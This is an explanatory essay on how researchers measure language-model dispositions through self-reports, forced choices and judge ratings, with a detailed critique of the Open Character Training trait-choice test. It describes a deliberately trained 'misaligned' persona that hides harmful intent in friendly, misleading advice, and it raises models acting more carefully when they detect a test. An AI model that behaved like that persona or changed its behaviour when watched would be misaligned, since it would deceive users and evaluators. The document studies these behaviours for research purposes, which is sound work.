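# Measuring the dispositions of language models by their choices and by judges' ratings

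## What a disposition is and how it can be measured

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Models used as assistants differ in manner as well as in skill. For example, one gives a firm recommendation where another hedges, and some agree with almost anything a user proposes. A behavioural disposition is a tendency like these to respond in a certain way across a range of situations. A trait is a named disposition, such as "methodical" or "sycophantic" (given to flattery and agreement), that people use to compare models or the characters that models play.

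Developers deliberately shape dispositions in post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and some publish descriptions of the character they intend. To measure the character that results, researchers mostly either give the model a limited set of options and infer a preference from what it picks, or let it write and have a judge, usually another language model, label or score the text. Many also give the model a questionnaire and record how it describes itself. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) review all three kinds of work in *Large language model psychometrics*. They use "trait" to mean a systematic pattern in a model's responses, and they make no claim about an inner psychological state behind it.

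### Dispositions, capabilities and single outputs

Philosophers often illustrate dispositions with a fragile glass. Fragility is the disposition, striking the glass is the circumstance that brings it out, and shattering is the manifestation, as McKitrick (1999) explains in *The Metaphysics of Dispositions*. A glass is fragile even when nothing touches it, and a sturdy glass may still break once through bad luck. Similarly, a single output from a language model is only weak evidence of the model's disposition.

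It can also be unclear what counts as a manifestation. Dissolving in water clearly manifests solubility, but the entry on dispositions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of whether a fragile thing has to shatter to manifest fragility, or whether cracking or splintering is enough. Similarly, a refusal, a list of warnings and a recommendation to wait might all manifest caution in a language model, so a researcher has to decide which of them qualify before counting them.

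The philosopher David Lewis, in *Finkish Dispositions*, credits C. B. Martin with refuting an obvious definition of a disposition, which is that a thing has it if it would give a certain response to a certain stimulus. Martin imagined a device that makes a dead wire live when something touches it. Anyone who tests the wire finds it live, though it was dead until the test. Similarly, if a model became careful only when a prompt looked like a test, its test results would be a poor guide to what it does for ordinary users.

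A language model's replies also vary by chance. For any prompt, the model has a probability distribution over possible continuations, and a setting called temperature controls how much its sampled replies vary. A claim about a disposition is therefore a claim about rates. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, draw 20 replies to each scenario and compute the share that recommend the action expressing the trait, which they call the trait-positive rate. Suppose a model advises waiting in 18 of 20 replies to a question about booking a flight, so its rate for caution is 0.9. If the rate drops to 0.2 when the same dilemma concerns a job offer, the 0.9 mostly describes the flight question and is little evidence of a general disposition, even if the flight question is sampled another thousand times. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026),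 in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, hold that a profile is meaningful only if it reappears when the items, the framing or the task change.

A disposition differs from a capability. Psychologists separate tests of typical behaviour from tests of performance, where a higher score is better. A model may be capable of listing every risk of an investment when a user asks for them, but still be disposed to recommend the investment whenever nobody asks. Capabilities and dispositions can affect tests of each other. For example, a weak model that fails to work out which option is risky will look bold by accident.

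A measured disposition may belong to the model in its default settings or to a persona, a character that a prompt or further training gives it. The two can differ, since a cautious model can play a reckless character. Ye and colleagues report that some researchers treat a model in its default settings as one individual, while others treat it as a population and use many persona prompts to draw different "respondents" from it, which measures how well the model can be steered. They also cite work by Han and colleagues suggesting that the values a model learned in training and the values it expresses on instruction depend on partly different internal components. A default score therefore can't be relied on to predict a persona's disposition, or vice versa.

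### One trait, three methods

Take caution, and put it to a model in each of the three ways.

For a self-report, the researcher gives the model a statement such as "I think before acting" and asks it to rate its agreement from 1 to 7. Other statements describe the opposite trait, such as "I make split-second decisions". The researcher reverses the scores for those, so that a 2 becomes a 6, before averaging. When the topic is values, researchers often call the result a stated preference.

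A choice-based measurement might give the model a lottery problem in which option A pays $50 for certain and option B pays $120 with a probability of one half and otherwise nothing. B is worth $60 on average, so a model that takes A gives up $10 of expected value for certainty, and a model that does so over many such problems looks cautious. The researcher should also run each problem with the labels exchanged. A cautious model will still choose the sure payment, whereas a model that merely favours the letter A will now choose the lottery. Favouring the letter A is a response bias, a tendency to favour a label, position or end of a scale regardless of the item's content.

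In a judge-based measurement, the model replies to a situation and a judge rates the reply. In one scenario from Taubenfeld and colleagues, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland and hasn't checked their work schedule or savings. All the human annotators preferred to wait, but Grok 4 recommended booking at once. A judge scoring replies from 1 (urges immediate action) to 5 (insists on checking first) would presumably give that reply a 1.

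| Method | Who answers | What is constrained | Who interprets the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | The model, describing itself | The statements and the rating scale | The researcher, with a fixed scoring key |
| Choice-based | The model, by picking | The options, and often the right to abstain | The researcher, with a counting rule or rating formula |
| Judge-based | The model, in its own words | The situation, and the rubric the judge applies | A judge: another model or a human rater |

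Many instruments combine features of different rows. Taubenfeld and colleagues wrote two opposing actions for each scenario and told the models to commit to one course, but let them phrase the advice freely. A judge then matched each reply to one of the two actions, rather than scoring it on a five-point rubric. In other designs, the model silently picks one of two traits to express, and a judge infers from the text which one it picked.

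Answers chosen from fixed options can be scored cheaply and automatically. Free text is closer to how people use the models, but someone has to read it. Ye and colleagues distinguish scoring by rule (counting words from a dictionary of trait terms, for instance), by model and by human raters. They also point out a complication for every reader, which is that a text can be about one value and fit the outlook of people who hold another. In their example, a reply says that wealthy people are not necessarily greedy and may care about the greater good. Annotators label it as expressing the value of power because of its theme, yet people who value conformity feel that it matches their own outlook. Two judges can therefore correctly give the same sentence different scores if one reports what value it is about and the other reports whose values it fits. Most judge prompts do not specify which of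 these to report.

### Revealed preference, and what a model's choice lacks

The literature also calls choice-based measurement "revealed-preference" measurement, a term from consumer economics. Before the 1930s, economists mostly explained purchases by the pleasure people expected from them, which nobody could measure. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed to "start anew" and define preference by choice alone, without reference to mental states, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) recounts.

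*Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019) says that a shopper who buys basket x reveals a preference for x over y if y would have cost no more, that is, if p·x ≥ p·y at the current prices p. Samuelson's weak axiom then requires that the same shopper never reveal a preference for y over x. Suppose bread and milk each cost 1, and she buys four loaves and two bottles for 6 when two loaves and three bottles would have cost 5. She has revealed a preference for the first basket. Later the price of milk rises to 3, so the first basket costs 10 and the second costs 11. If she now buys the second, she breaks the axiom, because she could have had the first for less. Later economists extended the test to chains of purchases, and Sydney Afriat showed in 1967 that a finite record of purchases passes a slightly relaxed version exactly when some utility function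 could have produced it.

In revealed preference theory, a shopper faces prices and has a limited budget, so she gives up one basket to get another, and she then lives on what she bought. A language model that answers "A" to a lottery question usually has no budget, pays nothing for either option and receives nothing afterwards. Calling its answer a "revealed preference" therefore makes it seem somewhat better supported than it is, because the theory's main safeguard, a real trade-off for the chooser, is missing. The label would fit better where a model acting as an agent had to spend limited time or money on what it picked.

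The lack of consequences also makes it harder to distinguish choices from self-reports. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one can treat people's answers about what they prefer either as verbal behaviour, which is further choice evidence, or as introspective reports on their own minds. When a model says which of two imaginary payments it would take, we can't tell from the format of the question which interpretation is right.

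Most economists have not gone as far as Samuelson in reducing preference to choice. Philosophers who regard preferences as states of mind tend to hold that a machine has none, though its behaviour may still look like choice guided by preferences. Functionalists judge by usefulness. Don Ross, whom the encyclopedia quotes, counts revealed preferences as real structures if they add to our ability to explain and predict behaviour. This standard suits language models well because a researcher can test whether a model meets it without settling whether the model has a mind.

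Two further assumptions from preference theory matter for test design. The first is that adding an irrelevant option to the menu should not change a choice between the existing ones. Sometimes it does, for good reason. A guest who would rather stay for tea than go home may leave if the host offers tea or cocaine, because the guest has learned something about the host. The options in a test prompt can likewise give a model information. The second assumption, completeness, is that for any two options the chooser either prefers one or finds them equal. A forced choice, where the model must pick one option, produces a ranking even if the model has none. An expanded choice also allows answers such as "equal preference" or "depends".

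### From paired choices to a rating

A test with many options often presents them two at a time. To turn the wins and losses into a single scale, researchers commonly use the Elo system, which Arpad Elo devised for chess players, or the closely related model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each option i has a rating Ri, and the probability that i beats j is

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rj − Ri)/400))

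Suppose a model repeatedly picks between traits to express, and "cautious" has a rating of 1,100 against 900 for "spontaneous". The gap is 200, so the exponent is −200/400 = −0.5. Ten to that power is about 0.316, so the formula predicts that "cautious" wins 1/(1 + 0.316), or about 76%, of these pairings. Equal ratings give 50%, and a gap of 400 gives about 91%.

The Elo version updates the ratings after each comparison. The winner gains K × (1 − P) points and the loser drops by the same amount, where K is a step size and P is the win probability that the formula gave the winner beforehand. With K at 32, both ratings move by about 8 points if "cautious" wins as expected, and by about 24 if "spontaneous" wins. The final ratings depend somewhat on the order of the comparisons. A Bradley-Terry fit avoids this by finding the ratings that best explain all the results at once.

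Only differences between ratings are meaningful. Adding 500 points to every trait's rating changes no prediction, so a rating of 1,100 for "cautious" shows how often it beats the other traits on the list but doesn't measure how cautious the model is in absolute terms. Comparing it with a different list of traits can change the rating. The formula also assumes that the traits can be ranked on a single scale. If a model prefers caution to warmth, warmth to wit and wit to caution, each by the same margin, all three get equal ratings, which don't show the cycle.

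### Reliability and validity

Psychologists assess any such score by its reliability and validity. Reliability is how consistent the score is across runs, items or raters. Validity is how well the evidence supports interpreting the score as a measure of the disposition it is named after.

| Property | What it requires | Example with caution |
|---|---|---|
| Test-retest reliability | The same test gives similar scores on another occasion | A model's caution score today is close to its score next week |
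| Inter-rater reliability | Different raters agree on the same text | Two judges give the same 100 replies similar caution scores |
| Internal consistency | The items of a test move together | Models that choose safely about money also choose safely about health |
| Content validity | The items cover the whole trait | The test includes hasty speech and hasty decisions as well as lotteries |
| Convergent validity | Different measures of one trait agree | Models that take sure payments also write advice that judges rate cautious |
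| Discriminant validity | The score does not merely track something else | Long or polite replies earn no extra points for caution |
| Predictive validity | The score forecasts other behaviour | Models with high scores check before they delete a user's files |

Each kind of reliability can look higher than it is. Always taking a model's most probable next word makes the model nearly deterministic, so test-retest agreement is almost guaranteed. Rewording the items is a harder test, and Ye and colleagues found that models often do poorly on it even when their internal consistency is high.

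Judges can also agree often by chance. If two judges each call 90% of replies cautious, they will agree on 82% of replies by chance alone (0.9 × 0.9 plus 0.1 × 0.1). Statistics such as Cohen's kappa correct for this by measuring how far the observed agreement lies between chance (0) and perfect agreement (1). If these judges agree on 90% of replies, kappa is about 0.44.

The usual index of internal consistency is Cronbach's alpha. For k items on a common scale with an average correlation r between them, it is k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r). Ten items with an average correlation of only 0.3 reach 0.81, and Ye and colleagues report that models often pass 0.8 on fixed-option personality tests. But alpha can be high even when models ignore what the items say. If some of ten models answer 2 to every item and the others answer 6, and all the items are scored in the same direction, the items correlate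 perfectly and alpha is 1. This is why Meyer and colleagues argue that high internal consistency does not by itself show a common trait.

Validity is harder to establish, and most users of a score care about predictive validity. This can be poor even when the test and the behaviour concern closely related subjects. Taubenfeld and colleagues found that self-reports poorly predicted what 25 models went on to recommend. Every kind of validity is also open to a doubt familiar to cross-cultural psychologists, that a questionnaire from one culture may not measure the same thing in another. Ye and colleagues argue that researchers must likewise test whether a human trait such as caution has the same meaning in a language model.

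### Several traits, each by several methods

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a design that tests convergent and discriminant validity together. They reasoned that every score reflects both a trait and the method used to measure it. Two questionnaire scores may correlate because the traits go together, or because some respondents choose high numbers on every item. A study needs at least two traits and two methods to separate these explanations.

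Their multitrait-multimethod design therefore measures several traits, each by several methods. A study might measure caution, warmth and assertiveness, each by self-report, by choice and by a judge's ratings. Each model then has nine scores, which give 36 correlations across a set of models. Nine of these are between measures of the same trait by different methods, such as a judge's rating of caution and the caution shown in choices. Another nine are between different traits measured by the same method, and the other 18 are between different traits measured by different methods. Campbell and Fiske required the same-trait correlations to be well above zero and larger than those between different traits, including different traits measured by the same method. They also looked for the same pattern of relations between traits under every method.

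Suppose, with invented numbers, that self-reported caution correlates 0.6 with self-reported warmth and only 0.2 with judged caution. The questionnaire scores then mainly reflect how the models fill in questionnaires. Judges' ratings can have the same problem. A judge that favours fluent prose may give fluent models higher scores for caution, warmth and assertiveness, and the three scores will then rise together because of fluency rather than the traits themselves.

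Campbell and Fiske put the reliability of each score into the same table, because noise alone can lower the correlation between two methods' scores. If the errors in two scores are independent, their expected correlation cannot exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. With reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, that maximum is about 0.63, so a correlation of 0.5 would be rather good agreement.

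The design needs many respondents, which is a difficulty for research on language models. With 25 models, an observed correlation of 0.4 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.69, and even that interval assumes that models from the same developer are independent cases. Researchers can get hundreds of respondents by running one model under hundreds of persona prompts, but the correlations then describe how consistently that model adopts the personas, and they may not hold for differences between models.

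## The trait-choice test in Open Character Training

Companies that build AI assistants use character training to shape an assistant's manner and apparent values, but they have disclosed little about how they do it. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first open version, with code, models and training data. Its test of what the training changed combines choice-based and judge-based measurement. The model makes a hidden choice between two traits, and a judge infers the choice from the model's reply.

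### Training the personas

Maiya and colleagues trained three small open-weight models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, with roughly 8, 7 and 4 billion parameters) to adopt each of 11 personas. Eight personas differ mainly in manner: sarcastic, humorous, remorseful, nonchalant, impulsive, sycophantic, mathematical and poetic. The other three have more to do with values. The "flourishing" persona tells hard truths and puts the good of humanity first, the "loving" persona offers gentle support, and the "misaligned" persona hides harmful intentions in friendly advice.

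Each persona begins as a constitution, a handwritten list of about ten first-person statements. One statement for the loving persona begins "My conversational tone is calm, patient, and supportive". For every statement, the researchers wrote five user prompts that could bring out the trait and had a larger model write 45 more.

The next step is distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. The larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answers the prompts with the constitution in its system prompt (the instructions a model receives before a conversation starts). The small model answers the same prompts without the constitution. Direct preference optimization, a training method, then makes the small model more likely to produce the larger model's replies and less likely to produce its own. The researchers leave the constitution out of the training examples so that the small model learns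 to act in character without being told to.

In the last stage, the distilled model writes its own training material. It gives 10,000 answers to ten prompts about itself, such as a request for a Wikipedia-style biography, and holds 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. The researchers then fine-tune it on all 12,000 transcripts, hoping it will fill in details of its character that the constitution omits. In one biography, the nonchalant Llama said its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI".

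### How the test works

The test has five steps:

1. A program draws two words at random from a list of 144 traits, for example "pedantic" and "supportive", and inserts them into a system prompt.
2. The prompt tells the model to respond in the manner of one of the two traits for the whole conversation, and adds that there is "no need to state or justify your choice".
3. The model replies to a random user message from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.
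4. GLM 4.5 Air, now acting as the judge, reads the reply and names the trait that the model selected.
5. The named trait counts as the winner of the pairing. After 25,000 judgements, the researchers compute an Elo score for every trait.

In *Opening the black box of character training*, Lambert (2025), who co-wrote the Open Character Training paper, compares the test to a tournament of thousands of head-to-head matches. He expects such tests to become common practice because they are easy to run. They need only a prompt and a judge, so researchers can also use the trait list on commercial models whose weights are secret.

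The test avoids some weaknesses of questionnaires. The model shows a trait in an ordinary reply instead of rating itself, and Maiya and colleagues cite earlier findings that models' self-reports correlate only weakly with how people perceive the models. There is no scale, so a habit of picking high numbers can't affect the result. If the order of the traits is random, a habit of picking the first one would add noise but wouldn't favour any trait. The WildChat messages cover many subjects, so the scores don't depend on one kind of question.

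With 25,000 judgements, each trait appears in about 350 pairings, while each of the 10,296 possible pairs comes up only two or three times. For a trait that wins about half its pairings, the standard error of the win rate is about 2.7 percentage points, or 19 Elo points. A change of 100 points after training is therefore unlikely to be sampling noise. But many scores in the middle of the ranking are close together, so the exact order of traits there means little.

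The Elo calculation also adds some uncertainty. In simulations with one clearly strongest competitor, *Elo Uncovered* (2023) found that, with the step size K at 16, that competitor's rating was 1,651 when the matches ran in a single order and 1,585 on average over 100 orders. With K at 1, the ratings were 1,539 and 1,529. Maiya and colleagues don't state their K or whether they averaged over several orders. Someone who repeats the test with different settings could get noticeably different scores from the same judgements.

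The results also depend on the trait list, which Maiya and colleagues describe as a broad but incomplete selection of interaction styles. It contains near-synonyms such as "methodical" and "systematic", which a judge could hardly tell apart in a reply about holiday plans, and words such as "organic" and "universal", which are hard to recognise in any reply. It also includes the names of seven of the 11 personas, among them "loving", "sarcastic" and "sycophantic". If a model trained to be sarcastic picks "sarcastic", this confirms that the training took effect but is less informative than a change in a trait that the constitution never mentions.

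### Three wordings of the instruction

To check whether the results were stable, Maiya and colleagues ran the test with three different instructions: "choose whichever trait you would most like to adopt", "choose whichever trait feels most like you" and "choose whichever trait randomly".

The instructions call for different choices, because a model could in principle want to adopt a trait that doesn't feel like its own, as a shy person may want to be bold. The "feels most like you" version is close to a self-report, except that the model acts out its answer. The random version can serve as a control. If a model chose at random and the judge recognised every trait equally well, each trait would win about half its pairings and all the scores would be about equal. Large differences in score would then have to come from something other than an expressed preference, such as the model's usual style,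 a failure to randomise or errors by the judge.

The appendix has nine charts of the changes after training, one for each model under each wording. Like the main results, they show the five traits that rose most and the five that fell most for the flourishing, loving and misaligned personas. Readers can compare these extremes across wordings, but Maiya and colleagues do not report a correlation between the full rankings. Two wordings could produce the same top five traits but rank most of the other 139 differently. The correlation between the random version and the other two would be particularly useful, because a high value would suggest that the model's stated reason for choosing makes little difference.

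Maiya and colleagues write that training suppressed opposed traits "in all cases". If those cases include the random wording, the trained models leaned towards their persona even when the prompt told them to have no preference. I think a habit of style would explain that more naturally than a preference between traits.

### What changed after training

Before training, most scores were near 1,000, but the three models differed. Qwen leaned towards "methodical" and "formal", and Llama more often chose "colloquial". Gemma favoured "enthusiastic" and "excitable", and its highest-scoring trait under the "most like to adopt" wording was "anxious".

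After training, the models favored the desired traits more and the opposed traits less. The loving and flourishing personas both lost "negative" traits such as arrogance, but the flourishing persona put more weight on ethics and less on sycophancy, while the loving persona was gentler and more contemplative. Misalignment training had roughly the opposite effect, making the models more argumentative and less remorseful. Maiya and colleagues suggest using such differences to revise the wording of a constitution.

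Maiya and colleagues take the fall in opposed traits as a sign that a model learns the spirit of its constitution and not just the letter, because the constitutions describe desired behaviour. There are two reasons to be careful about this inference. First, Elo scoring only moves points from one trait to another, so some traits have to fall whenever others rise. It matters which ones fall, and a drop in "arrogant" is stronger evidence than a drop in "technical" would be. Second, some constitutions do name what the persona should avoid. The loving one includes "avoiding harshness or judgment", and a statement for the misaligned persona begins "I discourage empathy, compassion, and prosocial behavior", so some of the suppression may come from the letter of the constitutions.

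The models also became more alike. Maiya and colleagues measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which for n traits without ties is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a trait's rank in one model and its rank in another. Identical rankings give 1 and unrelated rankings give about 0. The average over the three pairs of models was 0.44 before training and 0.87 after training on the loving constitution. With 144 traits, this means that the typical (root-mean-square) difference in a trait's rank fell from about 44 places to about 21.

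Some convergence is expected because all three models learned from the same teacher's replies. Noise may also explain part of the rise in correlation. Before training, the scores were close together, so small random errors could move a trait many places in the ranking and lower the correlation. Training spread the scores out, so the same errors would change the ranking less.

Other researchers have since built on the pipeline. *Persona cartography* applied a modified version to models with up to 32 billion parameters. *Side Effects of Character Training* used a different instrument, EigenBench, to look for unintended changes in values.

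### Does the character persist?

A high score for "gentle" doesn't show whether a model will stay gentle under pressure, so Maiya and colleagues added tests designed to make the model revert to the ordinary assistant persona. They compared full character training with distillation alone and with two methods that leave the weights unchanged. The first puts the constitution in a system prompt. The second, activation steering, adds a direction associated with the persona to the model's activations; persona vectors are a version of this.

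In the break-character test, the models answered 500 prompts, each followed by one of eight instructions such as "DO NOT ROLE-PLAY. Respond naturally only." A small classifier, trained on replies to prompts without these instructions, then predicted which of the 11 personas had written each reply. The classifier's F1 score combines the share of a persona's replies it identified with the share of its predictions for that persona that were correct, with a maximum of 1.

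Prompted personas often reverted to the usual helpful assistant. Steering held up well for Llama and Gemma but poorly for Qwen. The researchers tuned its strength by hand for each model, which may partly explain the difference. Full character training had the highest average score. These results add evidence that the choice test can't provide, because here the researchers don't offer the model a trait to adopt.

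The eight instructions don't all test the same thing. A sarcastic model that stays sarcastic when told to answer in the way that "feels most like you" is arguably following the instruction, but one that stays sarcastic when told to respond neutrally is ignoring the user. The average score counts both as robustness, though a developer might want only the first. The classifier also has no category for an ordinary assistant, so it must assign even a bland reply to one of the personas. Lambert says this method needs more work.

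The prefill test applies subtler pressure. The original, untrained model writes the first reply in a conversation, the user says "Tell me more", and the trained model has to continue. Nobody asks it to drop its character, but the first reply is in the ordinary assistant's voice. Training on the introspective data clearly helped on this test, as the first two rows of the table show. An outside review of *Open Character Training* notes that the test only covers openings by a default assistant, so it doesn't show whether the training also helps against openings designed to produce harmful replies.

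| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill F1, distillation only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Prefill F1, full character training | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Coherence win rate against prompting | 89.2% ± 4.2 | 93.4% ± 4.4 | 56.5% ± 6.2 |
| Coherence win rate against steering | 78.4% ± 5.2 | 94.4% ± 2.4 | 82.1% ± 6.8 |
| Coherence win rate against distillation only | 77.0% ± 4.1 | 75.4% ± 3.4 | 87.9% ± 3.1 |

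A persona can also be easy to recognise because it is absurdly exaggerated, and the coherence rows address this problem. One steered, sarcastic reply about vaccines degenerated into a long string of hyphenated words in capitals and lower case. GLM 4.5 Air picked the more coherent reply from each pair, given the persona's traits. It judged every pair in both orders, and Maiya and colleagues kept only the verdicts that stayed the same. Full training won clearly in eight of the nine comparisons. The exception was the comparison with prompting on Gemma, where full training won 56.5% of the time, only about one standard error above an even split.

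Judging each pair in both orders shows which verdicts depend on position, but dropping those verdicts can make a lead look larger. Suppose full training wins 45 of 100 pairs in both orders, loses 15 in both, and gets inconsistent verdicts on 40. Its win rate is 75% if the inconsistent pairs are dropped and 65% if they count as ties. Maiya and colleagues don't report how many verdicts they dropped.

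Maiya and colleagues also ran five standard capability benchmarks on the flourishing, loving and misaligned models. The misaligned Llama fell from 67.4% to 53.9% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. This drop may reflect disposition as much as lost ability, because the constitution it was trained on calls for plausible but misleading information. Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, also fell from 54.7% to 47.4% after it was trained to be loving. The standard errors are little more than one point, so this drop is unlikely to be noise, although Maiya and colleagues call only the misaligned models' reductions notable.

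### How judge errors change the scores

In the choice test, the judge sees only the reply, so any mistake it makes about the hidden choice enters the score. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that a model chooses "gentle" over "blunt" 90% of the time, and that the judge names the wrong trait in 15% of replies, whichever trait the model chose. The judge will record "gentle" as the winner in

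0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.78

or 78% of pairings. A win rate of 90% corresponds to an Elo gap of 400 × log₁₀(0.90/0.10), or about 382 points. At 78%, the gap is about 220. The judge's errors have removed more than 40% of the gap, though the model's choices are the same.

The table applies the same 15% error rate to other preferences.

| True choice rate | Observed rate | True Elo gap | Observed Elo gap |
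|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 57% | 70 | 49 |
| 75% | 67.5% | 191 | 127 |
| 90% | 78% | 382 | 220 |
| 99% | 84.3% | 798 | 292 |

The judge's errors shrink the measured gap most when the preference is strong. Even if the model chose "gentle" every time, the observed rate would be 85% and the gap about 301 points. But because the errors are symmetric, they never reverse a preference as long as the judge is right more than half the time.

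A real judge is unlikely to err equally often on replies where the model chose "gentle" and replies where it chose "blunt". *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* separates a judge's sensitivity, which here would be its accuracy on the "gentle" replies, from its specificity, which would be its accuracy on the "blunt" ones.

 

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a judge that misclassifies 10% of one class and 30% of the other. If such a judge recognised "gentle" 90% of the time and "blunt" 70% of the time, a model that chose each equally often would seem to choose "gentle" in 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 60% of pairings. The two traits would then be about 70 Elo points apart, even though the model has no preference between them. Across the whole list, traits that are easy to spot would tend to gain points at the expense of traits that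 are harder to spot.

The judge's errors also matter more for some pairs of traits than for others. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) shows that, under the Bradley-Terry model, reversing a verdict changes its log-likelihood by the gap between the two traits' scores. Confusing "methodical" with "systematic" does little harm if their scores are close, but mistaking "gentle" for "arrogant" distorts the ranking much more. The judge's overall accuracy would hide this difference because it weights every pair equally.

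Sometimes a reply shows neither trait. If a user asks for the capital of Peru, a one-line answer gives little sign of whether the model chose "nostalgic" or "competitive", but the judge must still pick one. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found a similar problem when judges compared the quality of two replies. Their average scores for the replies differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points on a ten-point scale, but when the same judges were forced to pick a winner, they often changed their picks on a repeat.

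If the error rates are known, a researcher can correct for them. With sensitivity q₁, specificity q₀ and an observed rate p, the estimated true rate is

(p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

In the first example, this gives (0.78 + 0.85 − 1) / 0.70 = 0.90, which recovers the true rate. But the error rates are hard to estimate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found that they varied a lot between judges and datasets, and that this simple correction could leave very wide margins of error. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) says that estimating the error rates requires examples with human labels. But when the choice is hidden, a human rater has to guess it from the reply, just as the judge does. A better check might be to instruct a model to express one trait of each pair, so that the right answer is known, and count how often the judge picks that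 trait. Maiya and colleagues report no such check.

The test assumes that the model chooses one of the two traits. But the three models don't write out any reasoning before they reply, so a model may never make a choice and may simply write in its usual style. The judge would then name whichever trait fits that style better, which could explain Qwen's apparent preference for "methodical". The score would still describe a disposition, but it would be a judge's rating of default style, not a measure of preference. It would help to separate these explanations if the same user messages were run without the two traits in the prompt and the judge were asked which trait fits each reply better.

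### One model as teacher and judge

GLM 4.5 Air wrote the replies that the small models learned to imitate, and it then judged which traits the trained models expressed. If a small model was trained on replies that GLM wrote to sound gentle, GLM may be especially likely to label that model's replies gentle, even if people would describe them differently.

This could exaggerate the effect of training. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model chooses "gentle" over "blunt" 75% of the time both before and after training, but the judge's error rate falls from 30% to 10% because the replies now resemble the judge's own. The observed rate rises from 60% to 70%, and the Elo gap grows from about 70 points to about 147. The model would seem to have become more opinionated even though its choices hadn't changed. Maiya and colleagues concluded that training made models more opinionated because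 the spread of scores increased.

*Preference Leakage* (2025) provides evidence that links of this kind can bias a judge. It found that judges favoured models trained on the judges' own output. The bias was more pronounced in smaller models and especially hard to detect on subjective questions. Those experiments measured favouritism between models, so they are most relevant to the coherence comparisons, where GLM chose between replies from its own students and replies from prompted or steered models. The comparison with distillation alone is less vulnerable to this bias, because GLM had taught the models on both sides.

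Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that their use of model-based judges "may introduce bias and circularity", and they recommend human raters and replication with other judges. Having a judge from another developer reread the same replies would show how far the rankings depend on GLM. If the spread of scores still increased and the correlation between models still rose to about 0.87, a style shared by teacher and judge would be a much less likely explanation for these changes.

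## Applying a training trait list to commercial models

Maiya and colleagues wrote their list of 144 traits to track what fine-tuning changed in small models. Krishna, Chadalavada and Jo (2026), in *Same Voice, Different Lab*, used the same list to compare nine models from different developers. Flaws in the test matter more in this second use, because a before-and-after comparison partly cancels them. If the judge overuses the word "methodical", the scores before and after fine-tuning are both too high, but the difference between them is still roughly right. When researchers compare different models, a flaw that raises "methodical" for all of them looks like a similarity between the models.

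### The nine-model study

The nine models were GPT-5.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Grok 4 Fast, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3 VL 235B, Kimi K2 Thinking, Ministral 14B and Trinity-Mini. To save money, Krishna and colleagues mostly chose cheaper members of each family, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of Claude Opus 4.5. They expect the results to apply to the rest of each family because models in a family tend to have similar capabilities and error rates. But models with similar capabilities can differ in character, so the results are better evidence about these nine models than about their developers' other models.

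Each model wrote 10,256 single replies, each under a prompt that offered two random traits. GLM 4.5 Air was again the judge. Krishna and colleagues mention "small modifications" to the original procedure but don't say which of its three wordings they used. The public data set contains 102,560 replies, enough for ten models. The tenth is presumably GPT-4o, which they compared separately with GPT-5.1.

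The models' rankings of the traits were similar. Spearman's rank correlation averaged 0.763 over the 36 pairs of models, which corresponds to a typical (root-mean-square) difference of about 29 places in a trait's rank. The correlations ranged from 0.636 (about 35 places) for Qwen and Trinity to 0.906 (about 18 places) for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1.

"Structured" ranked first for six of the nine models and no lower than ninth for the others. "Foolish" and "sycophantic" ranked among the bottom 15 traits for every model. The table gives the standard deviation of each trait's rank across the nine models, averaged over the traits in each band.

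| Average rank of the trait | Mean standard deviation (places) | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Top 20 | 9.2 | structured, systematic, precise |
| 21–50 | 18.5 | technical, elaborate, confident |
| 51–100 | 22.5 | reflective, decisive, verbose |
| Below 100 | 15.7 | excitable, passionate, competitive |

The nine models disagreed most about "poetic", whose rank had a standard deviation of 36.8 places across models. Random rankings would typically give about 40. "Poetic" was followed by "contemplative" (34.9), "simplistic" (34.4) and "playful" (31.1). Krishna and colleagues conclude that models share their strongest likes and dislikes and that their personalities differ in the middle of the ranking.

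Part of this pattern results from averaging ranks. A trait can average fifth place only if nearly every model ranks it near the top, but it can average 72nd either because every model ranks it about there or because some rank it high and others low. Some extra disagreement about middle-ranked traits is therefore unavoidable unless the models agree completely.

Krishna and colleagues also find weaker agreement at the bottom than at the top, and take this as support for the idea that training amplifies traits better than it suppresses them. But the difference comes mostly from their choice of bands. The top band has 20 traits and the bottom band has about 44, so the bottom band reaches much further towards the middle. Averaging the top 44 traits instead gives a standard deviation of about 14 places, close to the 15.7 at the bottom.

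### How precise the rankings are

There are 10,296 possible pairs of traits, so 10,256 trials average about one per pair. If a program draws the pairs at random, it will draw some several times and miss about 37% of them. The data therefore can't show which of two particular traits a model prefers. But each trait appears in about 142 trials (2 × 10,256 / 144), paired with various other traits, which is enough for a rough overall score.

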